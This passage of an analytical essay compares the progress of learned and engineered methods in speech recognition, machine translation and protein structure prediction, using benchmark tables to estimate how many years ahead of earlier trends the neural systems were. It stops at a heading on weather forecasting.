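Other laboratories soon tried deep networks on their own tasks. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, tested them at Google on spoken searches and on YouTube videos. Hinton and colleagues also describe an IBM experiment with broadcast news. The reductions tended to be larger when the engineered system did not adapt to the speaker:

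| Task | Network's training speech | Speaker adaptation in old system | Old | New | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls (development set) | 309 hours | No | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice search | About 5,800 hours | No | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Phone calls (development set) | 309 hours | Yes | 20.4% | 15.5% | 24% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | Yes | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
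| Broadcast news | 50 hours | Yes | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

These tasks differ in many other ways, so adaptation can't explain the whole pattern. But IBM's deep network gained only 1.3 points over the engineered system when both used features already adapted to each speaker, so a deep network did not automatically remove a third of the errors.

IBM also tried using a deep network to supply features to a Gaussian system. With 50 hours of training speech, this reduced the error from 18.8% to 17.5%. With 430 hours, the error fell from 16.0% to 15.5%, a relative reduction of only 3%.

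Google's voice search result is the best evidence that learned methods could also beat a leading system in practical use. The network made 23% fewer errors than Google's best engineered model for the task, which had a 16.0% error rate and had trained on much more speech. The network did benefit indirectly from that larger collection. Most of its own training recordings had no human transcripts, so the older model supplied the words as well as the state labels.

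Training the networks further and combining them with the older engineered systems lowered the error to 46.2% on YouTube and 11.8% on voice search. The engineered systems evidently still got some words right that the networks got wrong.

### The record before 2011

NIST's evaluations recorded the progress of engineered systems on phone calls. In its March 2000 test, which combined Switchboard calls with a harder collection, CallHome, the best single system came from Cambridge University and had an error rate of 25.4% (NIST, 2000). The next three laboratories had error rates of 29.0% to 30.2%, no real improvement on the 30.0% of a 1998 system from the company Dragon. This progress depended heavily on one strong team, as it did with ImageNet in 2011.

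Cambridge remained in front in 2002, when its overall error of 23.9% was the best in that year's evaluation, according to *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*. In slides from the same year, Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002), in *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard System*, compare three years of Cambridge systems on the Switchboard calls from the 2000 test. Microsoft later used the same calls as its development set, so they link the engineered and learned systems:

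| Year | System | Switchboard calls, 2000 test | Whole 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3% | |
| 2001 | Cambridge | 18.3% | |
| 2002 | Cambridge | 16.4% | |
| 2003 | Best in NIST's evaluation | | 20.4% |
| 2004 | IBM | | 16.1% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep network with adaptation | 15.5% | |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | |

Cambridge's 2002 system trained on about 280 hours of speech, slightly less than Microsoft's network did, and its error was 0.9 points higher. It combined six models and took 320 times the length of a recording to transcribe it. A faster version, which took ten times the length of the recording, had an error of 18.3%. Microsoft also had better text for its language model, which used transcripts of 2,000 hours of Fisher calls. When BBN added Fisher transcripts to its language model, without training on any more speech, its error on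 the 2003 test fell from 24.6% to 23.3%. Some of the small gain between 2002 and 2011 may therefore have come from the text.

The largest one-year drop among the engineered systems came in 2004, when IBM's error on the 2003 test was 21% lower than that of the previous year's best system. BBN and its French partner LIMSI cut their error by a similar proportion on another NIST test, from 17.5% to 13.5%. Both gains came near the end of EARS, a US military research programme that had greatly increased the amount of training speech. Chen and colleagues found that training on 2,100 hours of calls instead of 360 removed about 14% of IBM's errors. They attribute roughly half of that reduction to the better language model and say that improved methods contributed about as much as the extra data.

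Some of the improved methods were already partly learned. IBM, for instance, learned its correction to the hand-designed features from the speech data. Stolcke, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW*, added features from neural networks to a Gaussian system. This reduced the system's error on NIST's 2004 test by about a tenth, from 20.3% to 18.3%. They first estimated that training the networks on 2,000 hours of speech would take 18 months, so they had to find shortcuts. IBM's system reached 15.2% on the same test without those networks. Neural networks were therefore part of competitive systems seven years before Microsoft's result, though not yet the main part.

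EARS ended in 2004, and far fewer results on phone calls are available after that. NIST's 2009 evaluation in the same series, for example, focused on meetings. Without a regular contest to test the best engineered systems, it was easier to mistake a comparison with a laboratory's own baseline for a comparison with the best result to date.

### Did progress speed up after 2011?

By AI Impacts' method, the 2011 network was about eight years behind the earlier trend, on both the plain and logarithmic scales. Between 2000 and 2002, Cambridge's error on the Switchboard calls fell by an average of 1.45 points, or about 8%, a year. The further fall from 16.4% to 15.5% took nine years, but would have taken less than one at that rate. The trend rests on three scores from one laboratory, and other systems may have done better on these calls in the meantime, but neither problem could make the result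 a ten-year jump.

The fall after 2011 was much faster. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues) describes error rates on Switchboard dropping from 14% "just a few years ago" to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%. Microsoft's error rate fell from 15.5% in 2011 to 5.8% in 2016, an average of 1.9 points, or 18%, a year. If the 2011 starting point were 14% instead, the average fall would be 16% a year.

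Whether the rate of improvement changed after 2011 depends on which earlier years it is compared with. Error rates fell more than twice as fast as Cambridge's 8% a year on the logarithmic scale, but only about a third faster in percentage points. IBM's 21% reduction in 2004 was larger than the average annual reduction after 2011. Averaging the Cambridge and IBM gains gives about 12% a year for engineered systems while the evaluations were running. Learned systems improved faster than that, but by much less than a comparison with the quiet years before 2011 would suggest.

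If Cambridge's 8% yearly reduction had continued from 2002, the error rate would have reached about 5.2% in 2016. The actual record that year was 5.8%, about a year behind the trend. The close match may be a coincidence, because small changes in the early scores would move the prediction by about a percentage point. Still, the rapid progress after 2011 could have been the field catching up with its old trend after a long slow period.

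If progress slowed because engineered methods had reached their limit, the learned method deserves credit for restarting it. If progress slowed because the programme and its evaluations had ended, some of the later speed-up may reflect renewed effort. Engineered systems made their largest measured gain in 2004, which suggests they had not yet stalled when the programme ended. But that gain also relied on a nearly sixfold increase in data, which would have been hard to repeat every year.

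By 2016, the record was also close to human performance. Researchers had often cited a human error rate of 4% on this task, but *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) traces that figure to an unpublished "personal communication". Microsoft had professionals transcribe the 2000 test and found that their error rates on the Switchboard and CallHome calls differed by almost a factor of two.

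## Did neural machine translation overtake phrase-based systems suddenly?

On translation benchmarks, neural systems went from below the record to well above it in about two years. The first competitive ones, in September 2014, beat an ordinary phrase-based system but not the best one. By mid-2016 they led in most of the language directions at WMT, an annual news translation contest. On an English-German test with a score for every year, the 2016 record was about two years ahead of the earlier trend. Google Translate users saw a sharper change because Google kept its phrase-based system until it had a much better neural one.

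### Phrase tables and encoder-decoders

A phrase-based system combines several models that developers train separately. The phrase table lists possible translations, a reordering model estimates how phrases change places, and a language model estimates how natural the output is in the target language. A tuning program sets the weight of each model. The phrase table mostly ignores what surrounds a phrase, so fitting phrases together depends largely on the language model. Training the language model requires only text in the target language, which is far more plentiful than translated text. *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation* (Burlot and Yvon, 2019) notes that phrase-based systems can use language models trained on billions of sentences. Syntax-based systems, another engineered method, add rules about sentence structure.

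A neural system uses a single network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into numbers, and the decoder produces the translation one word at a time, estimating the probability of each possible next word from the source sentence and the words so far. In the earliest versions, the encoder represented the whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, and quality fell on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which keeps a separate list for each source word. Before each output word, the decoder takes a weighted average of these lists, with the largest weights on the source words most relevant at that point. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, for example, the network can put weight on both words, which lets it produce "l'" instead of "le" or "la".

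### Reaching the record in 2014 and 2015

The first large tests used English-to-French translation, on 3,003 sentences from the 2014 WMT contest. All the scores in this table come from the same test set:

| System | Date | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | 2014 | 33.30 |
| Best contest entry, phrase-based | 2014 | 37.0 |
| One network with attention (Bahdanau and colleagues) | September 2014 | 28.45 |
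| Five networks without attention (Sutskever and colleagues) | September 2014 | 34.81 |
| Networks with a dictionary for rare words (Luong and colleagues) | October 2014 | 37.5 |
| Eight networks with attention (Google) | September 2016 | 41.16 |

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) beat the phrase-based baseline by 1.5 BLEU points but fell 2.2 points short of the record. They averaged the predictions of five networks, one of which scored only 30.59 on its own. That score depended on reversing the source sentence, which brought its first words closer to the first words of the translation and added nearly 5 points.

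The baseline was reasonable. According to *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), the baseline's developers selected the most relevant training text instead of using everything available. Its language model also used 418 million words of text that the networks did not have. But the baseline did not hold the record, and some readers overlooked this. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) described the score of 34.81 as matching the best non-neural results.

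Small gaps in BLEU also depend on the scoring program. Sutskever and colleagues found that the record system scored 37.0 with the program they used, but 35.8 on the contest's own website. That 1.2-point difference is almost as large as their own system's lead over the baseline.

Bahdanau and colleagues reported "comparable" quality, but this applied only to sentences without unknown words. Their network had a vocabulary of 30,000 words in each language and replaced any word outside it with a marker. It scored 36.15 on sentences containing only known words, against 35.63 for the baseline. On the whole test, it was nearly 5 points behind the baseline and more than 8 behind the record.

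A month later, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) beat the record by half a point in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*. Their network marked which source word each unknown word came from, and a separate step looked up the translation in a dictionary. This technique raised scores by as much as 2.8 points, so the first neural record depended on a hand-designed step outside the network.

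English to German was harder, partly because German has many compound words and word endings. On the 2015 WMT test, a neural system from Montreal scored 22.4, against 24.4 for Edinburgh's syntax-based system. In August 2015, Edinburgh researchers roughly matched the syntax-based system, scoring 24.5 to 25.3 with ensembles of eight networks that split rare words into pieces.

Neural translation's first clear English-German win came in 2015 at IWSLT, a contest in translating talks, where Luong and Manning's system scored 30.1 BLEU. Bentivogli and colleagues (2016) compared it with four phrase-based systems by measuring how much editing each translation needed. According to their figures, as given in Sennrich's lecture *Neural Machine Translation* (2016), the neural output needed 21.7 word changes per 100 words, against 28.3 for one of the phrase-based systems, a reduction of 23%. Editors also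 had to move text less than half as often. The neural system had about as much translated training text as a typical phrase-based competitor, which also used 2.4 billion words of German text with no English translation. The neural system therefore beat strong competitors that had more data, but the test covered only 600 sentences from talks, which tend to have shorter sentences than news.

### English to German on one fixed test

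Sennrich also lists the scores of Edinburgh's English-German systems over four years, all on the 2013 WMT test. The 2015 neural score comes from Montreal's system.

| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 |
| Best of the three | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 24.7 |

The neural score rose by 5.8 points in a year. The first 3.1 points only brought it level with the best engineered score of 2015, so the best score in the series rose by 2.7 points.

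Between 2013 and 2015, the best score had been rising by 0.85 points a year, so the trend predicted 22.85 for 2016. The neural system was 1.85 points above that, equal to 2.2 years of prior progress. Using the 2016 engineered systems to estimate the trend, as with the ImageNet runner-up, gives a larger jump:

| Trend used | Yearly gain | Predicted for 2016 | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|
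| Best score, 2013 to 2015 | 0.85 | 22.85 | 2.2 |
| Best engineered score, 2013 to 2016 | 0.6 | 22.1 | 4.3 |
| Phrase-based only, 2013 to 2016 | 0.4 | 21.5 | 8.0 |

None of these jumps reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The last row shows the largest jump only because it leaves out the syntax-based systems, which had overtaken the phrase-based ones in 2015. The test stayed the same, so its difficulty did not change, but the results come from essentially one university and may not match the record for the whole field.

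A yearly chart also omits the steps in between. Edinburgh's published scores on the 2015 test rose from 24.4 for the syntax-based system to 25.3 for neural systems in August 2015, 26.5 in November and 28.1 by June 2016. No step was larger than 1.6 points, and the last score may be slightly inflated because the team used that test during development.

### What subwords and back-translation contributed

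Much of this progress came from two techniques that addressed known weaknesses of neural translation. The first splits rare words into smaller units called subwords. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted a data compression method called byte pair encoding, which starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit.

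Suppose the training text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" occur together nine times, so they merge first, and "es" then merges with "t". Later merges produce "low". The system can now represent "lowest", which is not in the training text, as "low" plus "est". Similarly, a network can translate a German compound that was not in its training text by translating the compound's parts.

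Splitting rare words into subwords scored up to 1.1 points higher than looking them up in a dictionary for English to German, and up to 1.3 points higher for English to Russian. The German gain of 1.1 came from splitting rare words into pairs of letters, while byte pair encoding gained 0.5 points in the same comparison of ensembles. Subwords reduced the weakness on rare words, but the syntax-based system still handled rare German words better.

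Back-translation made a much larger difference. To train an English-to-German system, developers translate German text into English with an existing system and add the machine-made English and the original German to the training data as a pair. The English may contain mistakes, but the network still learns to produce real German. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, used this method to raise a single English-German network's score on the 2015 test from 22.8, below the syntax-based system's 24.4, to 25.7. Another week of training without the new text gave no improvement.

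The effect was even larger in Edinburgh's entries for the 2016 contest, described in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016). The next table compares their scores with those of the best phrase-based or syntax-based entries, as reported in *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017). The two middle columns give scores for a single network. The final entries usually averaged several networks, and some used another network to reorder the candidate translations.

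| Direction | Best engineered entry | Network, no back-translation | Network, with back-translation | Final neural entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 23.7 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| English to German | 30.6 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 |
| English to Romanian | 27.4 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 28.9 |
| English to Russian | 24.3 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 26.0 |
| Czech to English | 30.4 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 31.4 |
| German to English | 35.2 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 38.7 |
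| Romanian to English | 35.4 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Russian to English | 29.3 | 22.5 | 26.9 | 28.2 |

Without back-translation, the network scored below the best engineered entry in all eight directions. Back-translation added 4.6 points on average and brought it roughly level in most directions. The final entries, most of which added averaging, were ahead in six. The scoring in the middle columns differs slightly from the rest, by up to 0.8 points for the final entries, but the pattern is still clear.

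Back-translation partly made the comparison fairer, since phrase-based systems had always learned from text in the target language. But researchers had tried back-translation with phrase-based systems years earlier, and *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that it helped neural systems much more.

### What human judges preferred

The final neural entries led by an average of 1.5 BLEU points across nine directions, the eight in the table plus English to Finnish. The lead was largest for German, at about 3.5 points in both directions, so the English-German series probably overstates neural translation's overall lead. Many of the engineered entries contained neural language models, so the lead over purely engineered systems may have been larger.

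Human judges generally agreed with the BLEU scores. They ranked Edinburgh's neural entries first, or tied for first, in five of eight translation directions. For Romanian to English, they also preferred the best neural entry to the best phrase-based one, although the neural entry's BLEU score was 1.3 points lower. But for English to Russian, they ranked a rule-based commercial system first, even though it had a BLEU score of 22.3 and the neural system had 26.0.

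Neural translations improved mainly in fluency. According to Sennrich, judges in 2016 rated Edinburgh's neural system the most fluent in all four directions they assessed. It ranked first for preserving meaning when translating from Czech and German, second from Romanian and only sixth of ten from Russian.

Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena found a similar pattern when they compared errors automatically. Neural systems made 15% fewer mistakes in word endings than phrase-based systems when translating out of English, and 8% fewer when translating into it. They made 13% and 12% fewer word-order mistakes, respectively, but only about 1% fewer mistakes involving wrong, missing or extra words. For talks in 2015, by contrast, word choice also improved noticeably.

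BLEU may have understated the neural gain in some settings. Shterionov, Nagle and colleagues, in *Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality for large-scale translation production*, trained both kinds of system on the same legal, medical and technical texts for the translation company KantanMT. The phrase-based systems had higher BLEU scores in all five language pairs. Three native speakers per pair then compared 200 translations without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred the neural ones in every pair:

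| English to | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU | Judges preferred phrase-based | Judges preferred neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.1 | 47.5 | 34% | 53% |
| Chinese | 45.4 | 39.4 | 24% | 39% |
| Japanese | 63.3 | 40.6 | 21% | 58% |
| Italian | 57.0 | 42.0 | 19% | 56% |
| Spanish | 54.8 | 49.2 | 28% | 62% |

Phrase-based systems reuse whole phrases from their training data, so their output shares more word sequences with a reference translation. A neural system can express the same meaning in different words and lose BLEU points. One correct neural sentence scored zero, while a worse phrase-based version scored 58. If BLEU was similarly biased at WMT, the real improvement in 2016 was larger than the two years of progress calculated from the scores.

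The KantanMT result isn't typical of BLEU comparisons on equal data. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang, 2016) compared neural and phrase-based systems in 30 translation directions on United Nations documents. According to Shterionov and colleagues' summary, the neural systems had higher BLEU scores in all but three directions, and in all but two after further training.

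### Where phrase-based systems still won

Neural translation needed more training data than phrase-based translation. For *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles trained English-Spanish systems on 386 million words of translated text and on progressively smaller parts of it.

| Words of translated text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
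| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system began to outscore the phrase-based one when both were trained on about 15 million words. With all the data, it led by 2.7 points. Giving the phrase-based system an extra language model trained on 2 billion words raised its score to 30.4 and cut the lead to 0.7. When neural systems overtook phrase-based ones in a given language therefore depended on how much translated text was available and what else the phrase-based system could use.

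Neural systems also did poorly when the subject or style was unfamiliar. Koehn and Knowles trained German-English systems of both kinds on law, medicine, computing, the Koran or film subtitles, then tested each on all five. When the training and test subjects differed, the phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of 20 cases. On legal text, the phrase-based system trained on medicine scored 10.2 and its neural counterpart 3.9. Phrase-based systems often left unfamiliar words untranslated, which made the problem visible, but neural systems could produce fluent sentences with little connection to the source. The neural system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

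When trained on all five subjects together, neural systems did better on medicine and subtitles, phrase-based systems did better on law and computing, and the two tied on the Koran. The phrase-based lead was larger in computing, at 44.7 to 35.3.

Neural systems were also weak on long sentences. For English to Finnish, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena found that phrase-based systems were better on sentences of more than 40 words, with similar trends in other translation directions. Koehn and Knowles found that the phrase-based system overtook the neural one at about 60 subword units, and they traced the neural system's poor scores on the longest sentences to translations that were too short.

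The low-data result did not last. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the neural systems in such comparisons had used settings suited to large datasets. They repeated the comparison with German-English talks and tuned the neural system for small amounts of data. The results with 100,000 words of training text were:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
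| Phrase-based | 15.87 |
| Neural, earlier settings | 0.00 |
| With newer standard techniques | 7.20 |
| With a smaller subword vocabulary | 12.10 |
| With smaller training batches | 12.40 |
| With more random dropping of words and neurons | 15.87 |
| With other settings tuned | 16.57 |

The tuned neural system beat the phrase-based system at every data size tested. Its lead was only 0.7 points with 100,000 words, but with 3.2 million words it scored 32.8, compared with 26.6 for the phrase-based system and 25.7 for the untuned neural system. In a Korean-English test with about 90,000 sentence pairs, tuning raised the neural score from 2.9 to 10.4, while the phrase-based system scored 6.6.

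In the 2017 comparison, the neural system was the poorly matched one, which made the engineered method look better than it was. But some of the 2019 improvements came from newer techniques, so a team with little data in 2016 may still have been right to choose a phrase-based system. Sennrich and Zhang also gave neither system extra target-language text, which removed one of the phrase-based system's usual advantages.

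Neural translation seems to have kept improving quickly after it took the lead. On the full set of German-English talks, published neural scores rose from 21.8 and 25.5 in 2016 papers to about 35 in 2019. A phrase-based system scored 28.2 by the same measure. The 2016 scores come from tests of training methods that may not have been attempts at a record, so the average rise of more than 3 points a year is only a rough guide to the pace.

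### The Google Translate switch

In late 2016, Google began replacing the phrase-based system in Google Translate with a neural one. Users of the affected languages saw translations improve suddenly.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports human ratings of both systems on 500 sentences per direction, using a scale from 0 to 6. It describes the result as a 60% reduction in errors, but this figure is the share of the gap between phrase-based and human translations that the new system closed. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the same ratings give a smaller reduction:

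| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

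The improvement was real on either measure, though the sentences were isolated and fairly simple. But it was an improvement over Google's own older service, and the gain over the best research systems was much smaller. For English to German, Google compared its single network's 24.6 BLEU on the 2014 test with 20.7 for a phrase-based system. Edinburgh's researchers had already reached 23.8 with one network and 25.0 with four in November 2015. Google's ensemble of eight scored 26.3, which was 1.3 points above Edinburgh's four-network result. Edinburgh had used back-translated text, and Google had not.

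The record on the English-French test rose in stages. Neural systems led the best phrase-based system by 0.5 BLEU points in October 2014. The lead had grown to 3.4 points before Google's result, which increased it to 4.2. Google's last refinement added 0.8 points, but human judges rated the translations no better.

Google had practical reasons to wait. Neural systems were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence. They had also been less accurate than phrase-based systems when trained on the very large datasets used for public translation services. Google's version used subwords, a scoring rule that favoured complete translations, and special chips to make translation faster. Once those problems were manageable, users received about two years of neural progress in a single update.

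## Do protein folding and weather forecasting show the same pattern?

Researchers had tracked progress in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting for decades before these fields moved to learned methods, which they did later than speech recognition and translation. Protein scores had begun to rise quickly by 2016, mostly without neural networks, then jumped in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. In weather, learned models overtook the best physics-based forecasts in 2023, by a margin equal to about five years of earlier progress.

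### A blind contest with a fixed score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well computers can work out this shape from the sequence of residues. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Entrants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

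The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives the calculation. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

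If 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the residues fall within the four distances, the score is 70. A random model scores between 20 and 30, according to the overview of the 2018 round by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), also titled *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, many of the atomic details are too. A model that scores near 90 is about as accurate as experiments can be.

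For many proteins, entrants can start from a template, the known structure of a related protein. Free-modelling targets have no detectable template, so they are the hardest to predict, and methods have differed most on them.

### The rise before AlphaFold

The best free-modelling scores hardly moved for about ten years before 2012. Researchers then improved them by using evolutionary data. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so comparing thousands of related sequences can show which residues are in contact. But if residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together without touching. Better statistical methods could separate direct contacts from these indirect links by considering all pairs at once.

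The next table shows what followed. Contact precision is the share of the most confident predicted contacts that were real. The third column averages the scores of the best model any team submitted for each protein, from CASP's summary of progress. The last column follows the best single team, so its scores are lower. It comes from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

| Year | Best contact precision | Best models from any team | Best team |
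|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27% | | |
| 2016 | 47% | 52.9 | About 40 |
| 2018 | 70% | 65.7 | Under 60 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | Little change | | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

Contact precision had stayed at 20% or slightly more for many years before 2014. In the 2016 round, 26 methods beat the best method from the previous round. Neural networks contributed to this gain, but the 2019 overview attributes most of it to the better statistics. Some teams were already using convolutional networks to predict contacts in 2016, but the leading team had not yet fully built them into its structure predictions. Deep networks clearly became dominant only in 2018.

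Predictions for proteins with templates also improved faster from 2014. According to CASP, their accuracy rose twice as much between 2014 and 2018 as between 2004 and 2014, or about five times as fast per year. Much of the acceleration therefore came before learned methods dominated the contest.

### Was AlphaFold ahead of the trend in 2018?

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, used a neural network to estimate the probability of each possible distance between each pair of residues. It converted these probabilities into a kind of energy function, added standard physics terms, and adjusted the protein chain to make the energy as low as possible. Like the speech hybrids of 2011, it was a learned method with engineered parts.

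Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who also competed that year, estimates in *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019) that AlphaFold's advance was roughly twice the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. His earlier blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, gives a more exact figure of about 1.8 rounds of progress in one. Rounds are two years apart, so AlphaFold was about 0.8 rounds, or 1.6 years, ahead of the trend.

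That figure depends heavily on where the trend starts. The blog post also says that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's. For the average over two rounds to come out at 1/1.8 of AlphaFold's gain, the round from 2012 to 2014 must have added only about a ninth as much. Combining these proportions with the flat decade before 2012 gives three estimates:

| Period used for the trend | Yearly gain, as a share of AlphaFold's gain | Years of prior progress |
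|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | 50% | 0 |
| 2012 to 2016 | 28% | 1.6 |
| 2002 to 2016 | 8% | About 11 |

Unlike ImageNet, CASP had enough earlier results to show that the pace had already changed. Averaging over the flat decade hides that change. The middle row is the most sensible, though AlQuraishi advised readers to take his measure with "a mountainful of salt" because it rests on so few rounds.

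The rest of the field kept to the recent trend, with the second-best team in 2018 making almost exactly one normal round's progress. AlQuraishi suggests AlphaFold made nearly two rounds' progress because its competitors' advantages were split between groups working separately. Jinbo Xu's group predicted distances but had a simple way of folding the chain, while Yang Zhang's group had an elaborate folding program but predicted only contacts. Without AlphaFold, their ideas might have been combined in 2020, so the 2018 result may simply have come one round early.

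The blog post also observes that the similar gain in 2016, which came from academic groups, produced few if any headlines.

### AlphaFold 2

In 2020 DeepMind returned with a new design, AlphaFold 2. It used the related sequences themselves as input instead of a statistical summary of them, and DeepMind trained the whole system together to produce the final structure. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on free-modelling targets.

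The size of this jump depends on the scale used to measure it, as it did for AlexNet. The published figures for the best team's scores in 2016 and 2018 are approximate, so the table uses 40 and 59. The shortfall is 100, a perfect score, minus the team's score.

| Scale | 2016 | 2018 | Predicted for 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT_TS | 40 | 59 | 78 | 87 | 0.9 |
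| Logarithm of shortfall (base 2) | 5.91 | 5.36 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 4.0 |
| 100 divided by shortfall | 1.67 | 2.44 | 3.21 | 7.69 | 11.6 |

On the plain scale, even perfect predictions would have been only 2.3 years ahead, because the score had been rising so fast. The trend in all three rows also includes AlphaFold's own gain. Leaving it out would make the trend slower and the jump larger.

In 2018, AlQuraishi extended the trend with AlphaFold included and wrote that average scores of about 85 might be possible by 2022. AlphaFold 2 reached that level on the hardest proteins in 2020, two years early. In his post on the 2020 round, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. He had not published that longer forecast, so it is weaker evidence than his forecast for 2022.

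The same post argues that AlexNet's win was incremental by comparison, and that AlphaFold 2 was more like reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012. The trend calculations don't support such a large difference, because the estimates for AlphaFold 2 overlap with the three to six years estimated for AlexNet. The gap to other entrants supports it better. AlphaFold 2's median score on the hardest proteins was 25 points above the next best, which removed about two-thirds of the rival's shortfall from a perfect score, while AlexNet removed 37% of the runner-up's errors.

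A stricter measure makes the break look even sharper. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, count how often the top team's models matched experimental quality. For proteins without good templates, the share rose from an average of zero in the previous three rounds to about 35% in 2020. For proteins with templates, it rose from 20% to 77%. But this measure leaves out the progress teams had already made below that threshold.

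Easier targets do not explain the gains. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the 2018 free-modelling results in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, judged the 2016 and 2018 targets about equally difficult. The organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds.

Blind testing also removes some doubts about other benchmarks. No team could tune its system on the answers, and the strongest groups predicted the same proteins at the same time, so the winner improved on the record and not only on its own baseline. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) states that the system learned from about 170,000 public protein structures and large public sequence databases. Other groups could also use these data, but the comparison was still not matched because CASP does not equalise staff, computing power or tuning effort.

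Other teams were improving too. The best 2020 entries other than AlphaFold 2 surpassed the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers roughly equalled the best results of 2018. CASP credits AlphaFold 2's models with helping to solve four experimental structures, but a later analysis found that other groups' models would have worked in some of those cases.

### Progress after 2020

The later rounds can't show whether AlphaFold 2 brought a level shift or a slope change, because scores were already close to the maximum. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report a small improvement in predictions of single-protein structures by 2022 and almost none by 2024, which they attribute to the limits of experimental accuracy. In some cases, the remaining disagreement between predicted and experimental structures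 may be due to experimental error. The acceleration from about 2014 is the clearer slope change, and AlphaFold 2 added a jump on top of it.

Related tasks had more room for improvement. For complexes of several proteins, accuracy at the surfaces where the proteins meet almost doubled in 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold's methods. The further gain in 2024 was smaller and may partly reflect easier targets. That looks more like a level shift, though one later round is limited evidence.

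Deep learning has not produced a similar jump for RNA, a related kind of molecule. In both 2022 and 2024, the best deep learning entries were no better than traditional methods, and almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was available. The most likely reason is that researchers have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so networks have less training data. As in translation, a learned method that outperforms traditional ones where data are plentiful may still do worse than them on a similar task with less data.

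### Learned weather forecasts

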